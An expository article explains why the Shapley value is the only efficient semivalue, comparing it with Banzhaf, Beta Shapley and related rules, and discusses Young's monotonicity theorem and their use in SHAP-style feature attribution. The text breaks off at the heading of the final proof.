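# Why the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue, and what feature attribution loses without efficiency

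## What does it mean for attributions to add up?

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve together and how much credit each player should get for the result. Its best-known rule for assigning credit is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. Since about 2010, machine-learning researchers have used the same rule to explain predictions, treating a model's input features as the players and giving each feature a score for its part in one particular output. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, made this practice common.

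Shapley scores always add up to the total that the players achieve together. Game theorists call this property *efficiency*. Other rules are efficient too, such as dividing the total equally among all players. The Shapley value is, however, the only efficient *semivalue*, a term that takes a few definitions to explain.

### Games and values

A *game* is a function v that assigns a number to every subset of a set of players, with v(∅) = 0. The players can be anything, such as the features of a flat. Suppose that a balcony raises the price of a flat by 10 (in thousands of dollars), a sea view by 30, and the two together by 60, because a balcony is worth more with a view. A parking space adds 15 whatever else the flat has. Then v(balcony) = 10, v(view) = 30, v(balcony, view) = 60, and v of all three is 75.

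The *marginal contribution* of player i to a subset S is v(S with i) − v(S), the change in v when i joins. The balcony's marginal contribution is 10 to a bare flat and 30 to a flat with the view, so no single number describes what the balcony adds. A *value* is a rule that still assigns one number to each player in every game.

Shapley wanted such a rule because game theory assumes that players can evaluate any prospect, including having to play a game. Infinitely many rules are possible, so he used axioms to narrow them down in his 1953 paper. The axioms are now usually stated as follows.

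- *Efficiency*: the players' numbers sum to v(all players). The three features of the flat must get 75 between them.
- *Symmetry*: players who contribute identically get the same number. Had the balcony and the view each been worth 20 alone, with the pair still worth 60, their scores would have to be equal.
- *Null player*: a player who adds nothing to any subset gets 0. The colour of the front door, if it never moves the price, scores 0.
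- *Linearity*: the value of a weighted sum of games is the same weighted sum of their values. If the price is the average of two valuers' prices, the balcony's score is the average of its scores in the two valuers' games.

A *dummy player* adds the same amount to every subset and should get that amount. A null player is a dummy player whose amount is zero. The parking space is a dummy player that should get 15. *Additivity* is the part of linearity that covers sums but not scaling.

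Shapley listed three axioms where modern lists have four, because his efficiency axiom included the null-player condition. Sobolev gives the original form in *Shapley value*, an Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry. Suppose players outside a group T never make a difference, meaning that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S. The axiom then requires the scores within T to sum to v(T). The set of all players is always such a group, which yields efficiency in the modern sense. If player i is null, everyone except i also forms such a group, and their scores sum to v(all players), so i's score must be zero. Anyone who drops efficiency therefore has to decide whether to drop both conditions or only the requirement that all players' scores sum to v(all players). In what follows, only that requirement is dropped, and the null-player condition is kept.

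### A prediction as a game

To explain one output of a model, we treat the input features as players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are known, minus the baseline output, which is the output when no feature is known. Then v(∅) = 0, and v(all features) is the *prediction gap*, the model's output for the given input minus the baseline output.

The flat becomes such a game if a model computes prices as 300 + 10b + 30s + 20bs + 15p, where b, s and p equal 1 if the flat has a balcony, a sea view and parking respectively, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is a flat with none of these features, for which the model outputs 300. For a flat with all three it outputs 375, so the prediction gap is 75. The subsets have the worths listed earlier, and an efficient value divides the 75 among the three features.

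To treat features as "unknown", one can set them to fixed reference values, average over reference values drawn from data, or average over the values that are likely given the known features. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe this choice as often the most consequential in Shapley-based attribution. Different options can turn the same prediction into different games, which matters for whether SHAP inherits Shapley's uniqueness result.

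In image classification, the players are pixels or larger regions. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, keep the pixels in S, replace the others with a fixed baseline, and take the model's raw score for one chosen class as the output. That score can be negative, and it can fall when a feature is added to S. They trained classifiers on pictures in which a red marker appeared on every dog and some of the cats, so that the marker could lower the score for "cat". Feature scores can therefore be positive or negative, so requiring them to add up to a given total restricts them less than it might seem. For example, scores of 20, 40 and 15 sum to 75, and so do 200, −140 and 15.

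Papers handle v(∅) slightly differently. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, allow it to be nonzero and require the scores to sum to v(all players) − v(∅). *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) treats v(∅) as an intercept and adds it to the scores to get the model's output, which for the flat is 300 + 75 = 375. The conventions agree because marginal contributions are differences, so subtracting a constant from v changes none of them. Explanation papers call efficiency *completeness* or *local accuracy*.

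People disagree about how much efficiency matters. Il Idrissi and colleagues regard it as the one axiom essential to explanation, because it ties the scores to the quantity the user asked about. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that people who only need to rank the players often regard it as a redundant normalisation.

### The Shapley and Banzhaf formulas

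In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where a coalition is a subset of players. This description does not specify how the random coalition is chosen, and two natural ways of choosing it lead to two different rules.

For the Shapley value, line up all n players in a random order, with every order equally likely, and credit each player with the marginal contribution to those ahead in the line. Averaging over the orders gives

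Shapley(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the members of S stand ahead of i: there are |S|! ways to arrange them and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the players behind.

For the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 for measuring voting power, toss a fair coin for every player other than i to decide who is in the coalition. All 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets are then equally likely, and

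Banzhaf(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

with the sum over the same subsets. *Semivalue* is the name for a family of such averages, in which the weight on a subset depends only on its size. As *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) puts the contrast, Shapley weights are uniform over subset sizes and Banzhaf weights are uniform over subsets. The gap between them grows quickly. With ten features, the feature's effect when it joins all nine others has weight 1/10 in the Shapley value and 1/512 in the Banzhaf value.

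The random line also explains why Shapley scores add up. In any one order, the players' marginal contributions sum to v(all players) − v(∅). If the balcony comes first, then the view, then the parking space, the contributions are 10, 50 and 15. If the view comes before the balcony, the view gets 30, the balcony 30 and the parking space 15. Every order sums to 75, so the averages do too, and the Shapley scores are 20 for the balcony, 40 for the view and 15 for the parking space. The coin tosses for the Banzhaf value produce a separate average for each player, and nothing forces those averages to sum to v(all players) − v(∅).

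Two games with three features illustrate this. The AND game is worth 1 only if all three features are present. The majority game is worth 1 if at least two are. The features are interchangeable in both games, so we only need to follow feature 1 as it joins each subset of the others.

| Feature 1 joins | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight | Change in the AND game | Change in the majority game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
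| ∅ | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| {3} | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

In the AND game, feature 1 makes a difference only when it joins {2, 3}, so its Shapley score is 1/3 and its Banzhaf score is 1/4. In the majority game, it makes a difference when exactly one other feature is present, so its Shapley score is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 and its Banzhaf score is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The three Shapley scores sum to 1 in both games, as efficiency requires. The Banzhaf scores sum to 3/4 in the AND game and 3/2 in the majority game, so they can add up to less or more than the prediction gap.

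The Banzhaf scores can also add up to the correct total. For the flat, they are 20, 40 and 15, the same as the Shapley scores, and they sum to 75. But a correct total for one prediction, or for a thousand, does not show that a rule is efficient, because an efficient rule must give the correct total in every game.

### Unanimity games

We can see why the flat behaves so well when the AND and majority games do not by breaking games into simpler ones. For a nonempty group T, the *unanimity game* u_T is worth 1 when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. It models a pure AND interaction among the members of T. The AND game of the previous section is the unanimity game for all three features.

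Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and the weights are unique. To find them, work upwards by size. Only one unanimity game is nonzero on the subset {1}, namely the game for {1} itself, so its weight has to be v({1}). On {1, 2} three of them are nonzero, two of which already have their weights, and so the weight for {1, 2} has to be v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}). The same step settles every larger group: its weight is its worth minus the weights of all the smaller groups inside it. With n players there are 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty groups and as many worths to match, so nothing is left over. Game theorists call these weights Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. A closed formula gives the same numbers:

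weight of T = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × v(R), summed over all subsets R of T.

For the flat, the weights are 10 for the balcony, 30 for the view, 15 for the parking space and 20 for the balcony and view together. These match the coefficients in the pricing formula, and every other weight is zero. In the majority game, each single feature has weight 0 and each of the three pairs has weight 1. When all three features are present, the pairs contribute 3 but the game is worth only 1, so the full group has weight −2. A negative weight like this indicates redundancy, since the third feature adds nothing once two are present.

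Both formulas are linear, so their values on unanimity games determine their values on every game. In the unanimity game on a set T of t players, the Shapley value gives each member of T a score of 1/t. The Banzhaf value gives each member 1/2ᵗ⁻¹, because a member makes a difference only if the coin tosses bring in all t − 1 others, which happens with that probability. Both give 0 to players outside T.

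The Shapley and Banzhaf shares are equal for t = 1 and t = 2, at 1 and 1/2 respectively. The Banzhaf scores of the flat therefore add up, because its price involves no interaction larger than a pair. The shares differ from t = 3 onward. At t = 3, Banzhaf gives each of the three members 1/4, which sums to 3/4, so each unit of three-way weight leaves the Banzhaf total 1/4 short. The AND game has a three-way weight of 1, so its total is 3/4. The majority game has a three-way weight of −2, so its total exceeds 1 by 2/4 and comes to 3/2.

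### What the word "only" ranges over

A value turns 2ⁿ subset worths into n scores, and efficiency requires only that the scores sum to one of those worths, v(all players). Many rules satisfy this condition. Equal division does, though it would give the colour of the front door as much credit as the sea view. So does a rule that credits each player with its contribution when the players join in one fixed order, though this rule violates symmetry. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two whole families of efficient rules. One allows any probabilities over the possible orders, and the other allows any nonnegative division of each dividend among the members of its group. Efficient rules need not be linear either. Li and colleagues proved that the egalitarian least core, which obtains its scores by solving an optimisation problem, is efficient and violates only linearity among the axioms they list.

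Efficiency singles out the Shapley value only in combination with other conditions. Shapley's theorem adds symmetry, the null-player condition and linearity. Other combinations also work. *ESENSC* (2026), which proposes a faster alternative to SHAP, cites a theorem that the Shapley value is also the only attribution method that satisfies efficiency, the null-player condition and an axiom about differences. Under that axiom, if the difference between what two players add to each subset of the other players is the same in two games, the difference between their scores must also be the same in both.

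The other way to make the claim true is to compare the Shapley value only with other semivalues. Nagarajan and colleagues do this when they call it "the unique efficient semivalue". The appendix on semivalues in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* leaves the restriction unstated: "The Eff axiom is specific to the Shapley value". This is true among the semivalues that the appendix discusses but false among values in general.

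Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) characterised the semivalues in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*. They considered efficiency a natural requirement when a value describes a fair division, but left it out because of a growing interest in values that measure the prospects of occupying a particular role in a game, where there is no total to divide. A feature score can serve either purpose. It can break down the 75 in the flat's price, or it can measure how strongly a sea view tends to move the model's prices, which may not require a total.

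## Why is the Shapley value the only efficient semivalue?

Voting shows why measures of each player's role need not sum to a fixed total. Suppose the players in the majority game are committee members, each of whom expects the other two to vote by tossing coins. A member's Banzhaf score of 1/2 is then the probability that the member's vote decides the outcome. The three scores can sum to 3/2 because they are probabilities of different events, two of which can occur in the same vote. Felsenthal and Machover (2005), in *Voting Power*, a history of attempts to measure such influence, trace much confusion to researchers who treated influence as a payoff for the voters to share.

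Dubey and colleagues dropped efficiency with such measures in mind. Their 1981 paper contains the results that Abraham Neyman and the team of Pradeep Dubey and Robert Weber had reached independently.

### The four axioms

The paper assumes infinitely many players, only finitely many of whom matter in any one game. A semivalue is a value that satisfies four axioms.

- *Linearity*, as in Shapley's list.
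- *Symmetry*, as in Shapley's list.
- *Monotonicity*: if v never falls when players join, no player gets a negative score.
- *Projection*: if v is additive, meaning that every subset is worth the sum of its members' individual worths, each player gets its own worth v({i}).

Machine-learning papers often define semivalues more briefly, as the rules that satisfy all of Shapley's axioms except efficiency. *Beta Shapley* (2021) and *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which score training examples by their contribution to a model's performance, both use this definition. With the modern list of axioms, it is too broad. Doubling every Shapley score preserves linearity, symmetry and the null-player condition, but gives the parking space 30 instead of 15. Projection rules out such multiples, and monotonicity rules out negative weights.

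The null-player condition isn't one of the four axioms, but it follows from them. In the unanimity game u_T, worth never falls when players join, so a player j outside T scores at least 0. A second game is the additive game in which each member of T is worth 1, minus u_T. Its worth rises by 1 with each member of T who joins, except the last, who adds 1 − 1 = 0. It never falls either, so j again scores at least 0. By linearity, j's score in this second game is its score in the additive game, which is 0 by projection, minus its score in u_T. Its score in u_T is therefore also at most 0, so it must be 0. Any game in which j is null is a weighted sum of unanimity games for groups without j, so by linearity j scores 0 in every such game.

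### From axioms to weights

For a fixed number of players n, symmetry gives every member of a unanimity game on t players the same score, whichever t players form the group, and outsiders get 0. A semivalue is therefore completely described by n numbers, one for each group size. In the 1979 version of their paper, Dubey and colleagues derive this count from linearity and symmetry alone. Those two properties are not enough, because equal division has both and still gives outsiders a share. The rest of the proof works once it is established that outsiders get 0.

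We can also build from n simple rules, one for each s from 0 to n − 1. Rule s credits player i with its average marginal contribution to the subsets of exactly s other players. For s = 0, this is the player's *stand-alone worth*, v({i}). For s = n − 1, it is the *leave-one-out* score, the amount by which v drops when the player leaves the full set.

None of these rules is a combination of the others. In the game that is worth 1 when more than s players are present and 0 otherwise, a player changes the worth only by joining exactly s others, so the rule for size s gives 1 and every other rule gives 0. Since n numbers describe a semivalue and the n rules are independent, every semivalue is a weighted sum of these rules, with weights c₀, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁.

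The same test game gives each player a score of cₛ, so monotonicity requires every cₛ to be nonnegative. In an additive game, all n averages for player i equal v({i}), so projection requires the weights to sum to 1. A semivalue is therefore a weighted mean of these n averages. *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) uses this weighted mean to score features and chooses the weights to suit a goal the user specifies.

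A player can join C(n − 1, s) different subsets of size s, where C(n − 1, s) is the number of ways to pick s players from n − 1. Spreading cₛ evenly over them gives each subset the weight pₛ = cₛ / C(n − 1, s), and the semivalue becomes

score(i) = Σ pₛ × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], with pₛ ≥ 0 and Σ C(n − 1, s) pₛ = 1.

The first sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i, with s = |S|, and the second runs over all sizes s from 0 to n − 1. Conversely, any weights that meet these two conditions define a semivalue, and different weights define different semivalues. The monotonicity axiom concerns only games whose value never falls when a player joins, but linearity extends the formula to all games, including those in which a feature lowers the prediction.

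### A proof by matching coefficients

The next step, which is the first to use efficiency, is to add up the scores of all n players and count how often each subset's worth appears in the total. *Semivalues* (Carreras and Giménez, 2010) carries out this calculation.

Take a subset T with t members. Its worth appears with a plus sign when one of its own members is the last to join, which gives t terms with weight pₜ₋₁. It appears with a minus sign when one of the n − t outsiders joins it, which gives n − t terms with weight pₜ. The total is therefore

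n·pₙ₋₁·v(all players) + Σ [ t·pₜ₋₁ − (n − t)·pₜ ] × v(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T other than the empty set and the full set.

An efficient rule must make this equal v(all players) in every game. One such game is worth 1 on a single subset T and 0 on every other subset, so the bracket for that T has to be zero. Another is worth 1 on the full set only, so the coefficient of v(all players) has to be 1. This gives

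n·pₙ₋₁ = 1, and t·pₜ₋₁ = (n − t)·pₜ for 0 < t < n.

These conditions leave no freedom. The weight on joining all the others is pₙ₋₁ = 1/n. Setting t = n − 1 then gives pₙ₋₂ = 1/(n(n − 1)), setting t = n − 2 gives pₙ₋₃ = 2/(n(n − 1)(n − 2)), and so on down to p₀. The general term is

pₛ = s! (n − s − 1)! / n!,

which is the Shapley weight. Since the Shapley value is efficient, it is the one efficient semivalue.

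The weights can be pictured as water flowing from the empty set to the full set along every step that adds one player. For a subset T of size t, the inflow is t·pₜ₋₁ and the outflow is (n − t)·pₜ. Efficiency requires the two to be equal for every subset between the empty set and the full set. In terms of cₜ, the total weight on size t, this condition simplifies to cₜ₋₁ = cₜ. All n of these total weights are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/n.

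With three players, the sum of their values contains v of each single player with coefficient p₀ − 2p₁, v of each pair with coefficient 2p₁ − p₂, and v of all three with coefficient 3p₂. Efficiency requires these coefficients to be 0, 0 and 1, which gives the Shapley weights p₀ = 1/3, p₁ = 1/6 and p₂ = 1/3. Under any other semivalue, the sum depends on the worths of smaller subsets.

| Rule | p₀, p₁, p₂ | Each single player | Each pair | All three |
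|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Stand-alone worth | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the flat, the values of the three single features sum to 55, the values of the three pairs sum to 130, and all three features together are worth 75. The Banzhaf total is −55/4 + 130/4 + 3 × 75/4 = 75, which is correct only because the errors cancel. The leave-one-out total is 3 × 75 − 130 = 95.

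The calculation doesn't require the weights to be nonnegative or sum to 1, which are the conditions that monotonicity and projection impose on semivalues. Even without these conditions, so that weights could be negative, the Shapley value would be the only efficient rule whose weights depend on subset size alone.

Banzhaf scores can be rescaled to sum to v(all players), but the result is no longer a semivalue. The review *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) notes that rescaling destroys additivity. For example, suppose three features are jointly worth 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise, and a fourth feature always adds 1. The Banzhaf scores are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1, which sum to 7/4 instead of 2. Multiplying by 8/7 corrects the total but raises the fourth feature's score to 8/7, although it adds exactly 1 to every subset. Rescaling the scores for the three-feature part and the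 fourth feature separately would give 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026), which lets the weights vary with the cohesion of a coalition, also reports that normalising its scores restores efficiency but loses additivity.

### Players who change nothing

So far nothing connects the weights for three players with the weights for four. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) gives the example of a rule that uses the Shapley value when the number of players is odd and the Banzhaf value when it is even. This rule satisfies the four axioms for any fixed number of players. But adding the colour of the front door to the three-feature AND game would lower the value of each of the other features from 1/3 to 1/4, although the door's colour never affects the output.

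The unlimited supply of players in Dubey and colleagues' set-up excludes this rule. A game among three players is also a game among four, the fourth being null, and the scores must agree. Suppose a null player d joins a game of n players. Each subset S of the players other than i now comes in two versions, one with d and one without, and i contributes the same amount to both. Writing pₛ(n) for the weight with n players, we get

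pₛ(n) = pₛ(n + 1) + pₛ₊₁(n + 1).

The Shapley weights satisfy the recursion. For example, the two-player weights are both 1/2, which equals the sum of adjacent three-player weights, 1/3 + 1/6. Pritchard, Reyhani and Wilson (2012) recall in *Power measures derived from the sequential query process* that the recursion is necessary and sufficient for the weights to form a single semivalue across all numbers of players.

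Some three-player semivalues have no extension to larger games. Suppose each player gets its average contribution to a single other player, so that p₀ = 0, p₁ = 1/2 and p₂ = 0. The recursion then requires the four-player weights to satisfy p₀ + p₁ = 0, p₁ + p₂ = 1/2 and p₂ + p₃ = 0. Since weights cannot be negative, the first and third equations make all four weights zero, which contradicts the second.

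### One probability distribution for each semivalue

The semivalues that do extend have a simple description. Each corresponds to exactly one probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1, and each such distribution gives a semivalue. To find player i's score, draw a number x from μ, let every other player be present independently with probability x, and take i's expected marginal contribution to the players present. A given subset of s players out of the n − 1 others then has the weight

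pₛ(n) = ∫ xˢ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ dμ(x).

Dubey and colleagues also describe the procedure in terms of arrival times. Player i arrives at a time drawn from μ and joins whoever is already there, while every other player arrives at a time drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If μ is uniform, i arrives like everyone else, and the order of arrival is the random line behind the Shapley formula. If μ is anything else, the calculation for each player draws that player's arrival time from a different distribution than everyone else's, so the calculations for different players no longer share one random line.

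It is easy to check that every such distribution gives a semivalue. Showing that no other semivalues exist is harder, and the paper gives two proofs.

One proof uses moments. The kth *moment* of a distribution is the average of xᵏ. Let mₖ be the weight on joining all k other players in a game of k + 1 players, so m₀ = 1. The recursion gives every other weight by subtraction. With two players, p₀ = 1 − m₁, and with three players, p₁ = m₁ − m₂ and p₀ = 1 − 2m₁ + m₂. All these differences must be nonnegative. By a classical theorem, a sequence that starts at 1 and meets this condition for every number of players is the sequence of moments of exactly one distribution on the interval from 0 to 1.

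The other proof fixes player i and treats the set of other players present as random. For any finite set of other players, the semivalue's weights give the probability that each subset is the one present. The recursion makes these probabilities consistent from one set to the next, and symmetry makes them independent of the players' names. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence of yes-or-no events whose order does not matter behaves like tosses of a single coin whose bias was first picked at random. Here each event is whether another player is present, and μ is the distribution of the bias.

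De Finetti's theorem also explains why the three-player rule with p₁ = 1/2 fails to extend. The rule requires exactly one of the other two players to be present, so one player's presence guarantees the other's absence. Tosses of a common coin cannot guarantee this, however we choose the coin's bias.

### A proof by moments

Another way to prove uniqueness uses the distribution μ. In the unanimity game on t players, a member changes the value only when the other t − 1 are all present. Given x, this happens with probability xᵗ⁻¹, so each member's score is the average of xᵗ⁻¹ over μ, which is the moment mₜ₋₁. The t members' scores therefore sum to t × mₜ₋₁.

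The game is worth 1 when everyone is present, so efficiency requires mₜ₋₁ = 1/t for every t. The uniform distribution has these moments, because the integral of xᵗ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/t. No other distribution on this interval has them, because two distributions with the same moments give every polynomial the same average, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the interval as closely as we like. So μ is uniform and the semivalue is the Shapley value. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so a semivalue that is efficient in those games is efficient in every game.

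The requirement must hold for every t. Suppose x is either about 0.211 or about 0.789 (exactly 1/2 ± √3/6), each with probability 1/2. The first three moments of this distribution are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the same as for the uniform distribution, so the resulting semivalue gives exactly the Shapley scores in every game with up to four players. Its fourth moment is 7/36 instead of 1/5, so in the AND game on five players the scores sum to 35/36. Testing only games with up to four players would therefore miss the difference. The proof by coefficients avoids this problem because it treats each number of players separately and needs only finitely many conditions for each.

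### Where the familiar rules sit

A semivalue mostly counts a player's contributions to small subsets if its distribution is concentrated near x = 0, and to large subsets if it is concentrated near x = 1.

The Banzhaf value puts all the probability at x = 1/2, so each other player is present with probability 1/2. The *weighted Banzhaf value* replaces 1/2 with another fixed number τ. Carreras and Giménez study these rules as binomial semivalues. The rule becomes leave-one-out at τ = 1, where all the other players are always present, and the stand-alone worth at τ = 0, where none are.

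*Beta Shapley values*, which Yongchan Kwon and James Zou introduced for scoring training data, spread the probability smoothly, with a density proportional to xᵝ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵅ⁻¹, where α and β are both at least 1. (Li and colleagues print both exponents with the opposite sign, which must be a slip, because the integral would then be infinite when either parameter is 2 or more.) With α = β = 1 the density is flat and the rule is the Shapley value. Raising β moves the weight towards large subsets, and raising α moves it towards small ones, where Kwon and Zou expected the effect of one training example to show more clearly.

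The following table compares the rules on the three-feature AND game, worth 1, and on the flat, worth 75.

| Rule | Distribution of x | Each member's score in a unanimity game on t players | Total, AND game | Total, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone worth | always 0 | 1 if t = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Beta Shapley, α = 2, β = 1 | density 2(1 − x) | 2/(t(t + 1)) | 1/2 | 68.3 |
| Banzhaf | always 1/2 | 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ | 3/4 | 75 |
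| Shapley | uniform | 1/t | 1 | 75 |
| Beta Shapley, α = 1, β = 2 | density 2x | 2/(t + 1) | 3/2 | 81.7 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, τ = 0.8 | always 0.8 | 0.8ᵗ⁻¹ | 1.92 | 87 |
| Leave-one-out | always 1 | 1 | 3 | 95 |

The flat's price includes one interaction, the extra 20 that the balcony and the view add when the flat has both. Each of the two gets 20 × m₁, where m₁ is the mean of x. The attributions therefore total 55 + 40m₁, which is 75 for any distribution with mean 1/2.

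Pritchard and colleagues arrived at the rule with density 2x in 2012, before it had its current name. In their model, someone approaches voters in random order until the voters approached so far could win. They measured how hard it is to pass anything by the expected number of approaches, and scored each voter by how much this number changes without that voter. After scaling, the score is the Beta Shapley value with α = 1 and β = 2.

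The density also limits how much the scores' total can differ from v(all players). Dubey and colleagues proved that a semivalue is continuous exactly when μ has a bounded density. Continuity here means that the scores are bounded by the size of the game, however many players there are. If the density never exceeds M, the semivalue gives no subset more than M times its Shapley weight. So in a game whose value never falls when players join, the scores sum to at most M × v(all players). For the two Beta Shapley values in the table, M = 2. The Banzhaf value puts all its probability at one point, so it has no such bound. In a majority vote among 101 people, each voter's Banzhaf score is about 0.08, and the scores sum to about 8 although the game is worth 1.

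### The total determines the semivalue

Neither proof relies on the particular total that efficiency requires. If we know what a semivalue's scores sum to in every game, we know the sum t × mₜ₋₁ in every unanimity game, hence all the moments, hence μ. For a fixed number of players, the coefficients in the total determine the weights. The coefficient of v(all players) gives pₙ₋₁, those of the subsets one player smaller then give pₙ₋₂, and so on. Specifying any attainable total for every game therefore determines exactly one semivalue, which is the Shapley value when the total is v(all players).

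Two different semivalues can have the same total score in a single game. Carreras and Giménez work through the Catalan parliament of 2003–2007, in which five parties had 46, 42, 23, 15 and 9 seats and 68 were needed to pass a vote. They use a semivalue whose weights p₀ to p₄ are 5/48, 4/48, 3/48, 2/48 and 1/48. Its scores sum to 13/8, and so do the Banzhaf scores. But in an AND game on three players, their semivalue's scores sum to 1/2 and the Banzhaf scores sum to 3/4.

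Projection fixes the total at 1 for a unanimity game on one player, so no semivalue's scores can always sum to 2 × v(all players). The moments also constrain one another. If a semivalue's scores in a two-player AND game sum to 1, then m₁ = 1/2. The average of x² is at least the square of the average of x, so m₂ is at least 1/4, and the scores in a three-player AND game sum to at least 3/4. They sum to exactly 3/4 only if x never varies, which makes the rule the Banzhaf value. Totals of 1 for pairs and 3/4 for triples therefore identify the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value can't be identified from the totals for any finite list of group sizes.

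The Banzhaf total in a general game is Σ (2t − n) × v(T) / 2ⁿ⁻¹, summed over all subsets T, with t the size of T. In a voting game, a voter has a *swing* whenever joining a losing group makes it win, and the total is the number of all voters' swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. In the majority game, each of the three voters has two swings, so the total is 6/4 = 3/2. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) derives the Banzhaf index from axioms that use this swing count where the Shapley value's axioms use efficiency. *Alternative Axiomatic Characterizations of the Shapley and Banzhaf Values* (Feltkamp, 1995) extends the parallel from voting to all games.

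The two characterisations are equally valid mathematically, but the Shapley value's total is easier to justify before choosing a rule. Someone explaining a price of 375 against a baseline of 300 has a reason to want scores that sum to the difference, 75, whatever method produces them. It is harder to find a reason to want scores that sum to a quarter of the pairs' worths, minus a quarter of the single features' worths, plus three quarters of 75, unless one has already chosen the coin-toss rule.

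## How does Young's theorem single out the Shapley value?

The semivalue theorem compares the Shapley value only with other linear rules. Linearity makes the algebra easy, but it is not obvious why a fair division of a flat's price should be linear. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) describes additivity as technically desirable but less compelling than the rest of Shapley's axioms.

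In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), the economist Peyton Young proved, without assuming linearity, that the Shapley value is the only value that is symmetric, efficient and strongly monotonic. He first circulated the proof as a short working paper, then published the theorem in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985).

### Strong monotonicity

A value is *strongly monotonic* if it assigns a player at least as much in one game as in another whenever each of the player's marginal contributions is at least as large in the first game. SHAP papers call this property consistency.

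Suppose retraining changes the pricing model so that the balcony and the view together add an extra 26 instead of 20, and the parking space adds 5 instead of 15. The balcony's marginal contribution is still 10 without the view, but with the view it rises from 30 to 36. Neither contribution has fallen, so strong monotonicity requires that the balcony's score not fall, even though the prediction gap has shrunk from 75 to 71. The balcony's Shapley score rises from 20 to 23. Equal division lowers its score from 25 to about 23.7, so equal division is not strongly monotonic.

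Young's strong monotonicity strengthens an earlier condition by Nimrod Megiddo, which requires that no player's number fall when v(all players) rises and every other worth stays the same. Megiddo showed in 1974 that the nucleolus, a well-known efficient rule, violates even this condition. But equal division satisfies it, so it is too weak to single out the Shapley value. Strong monotonicity also covers changes to the worths of smaller groups. In the 1985 paper, Young recommended the Shapley value for applications in which the game changes, such as dividing the costs of a joint project.

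### Marginality

If all of a player's marginal contributions are the same in two games, strong monotonicity applies in both directions, so the player's number must be the same in both. Strong monotonicity therefore implies a weaker condition, *marginality*, under which a player's number depends only on its own marginal contributions. This is the only part of strong monotonicity that Young's proof uses. The Shapley value is strongly monotonic, so requiring either condition leads to the same result.

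When player i joins a subset S, the change in v is the sum of the weights of all groups made up of i and zero or more members of S, so i's marginal contributions depend only on the weights of groups that contain i. Conversely, we can recover those weights from the marginal contributions by working upwards by size, starting with v({i}). So marginality means that adding or deleting a unanimity game for a group without i doesn't change i's number. Casajus (2012), in *Topics in Cooperative Game Theory*, credits this form of the axiom to Chun (1989).

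Under marginality, the balcony's score in the original pricing model can depend on its own weight of 10 and on the weight of 20 it shares with the view, but not on the weights of the view alone or the parking space.

### How Young's axioms relate to Shapley's

The Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, but none of Shapley's axioms requires such an average. De Clippel and Serrano (2005), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, find this surprising at first glance and credit Young with a key part of the explanation.

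Young pointed out that Shapley's axioms already imply marginality. Suppose player i has the same marginal contributions in two games v and w. Then i adds nothing to any subset in the game v − w, so i's score in that game is 0 by the null-player condition. By linearity, this score is the difference between i's scores in v and w, so the two scores are equal. Every value that satisfies linearity and the null-player condition therefore satisfies marginality.

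Marginality alone implies neither linearity nor the null-player condition, and Casajus gives a simple counterexample for each. The first rule gives each player the square of its stand-alone worth, v({i})², which depends only on the player's own marginal contributions but is not linear. The second rule adds 1 to every Shapley score, so it still satisfies marginality but gives null players 1 instead of 0. Young's theorem shows that marginality, efficiency and symmetry together imply both linearity and the null-player condition.

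Young's theorem is stronger than Shapley's in the sense that it implies Shapley's uniqueness result, because any value that satisfies Shapley's four axioms also satisfies Young's.

De Clippel and Serrano also find marginality easier to defend than additivity. Marginality restricts the information a score may use, while additivity requires the formula to take a particular form. Someone can argue that a balcony's score should not depend on what parking is worth without having a view on how to combine the scores from two pricing models.

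### The proof

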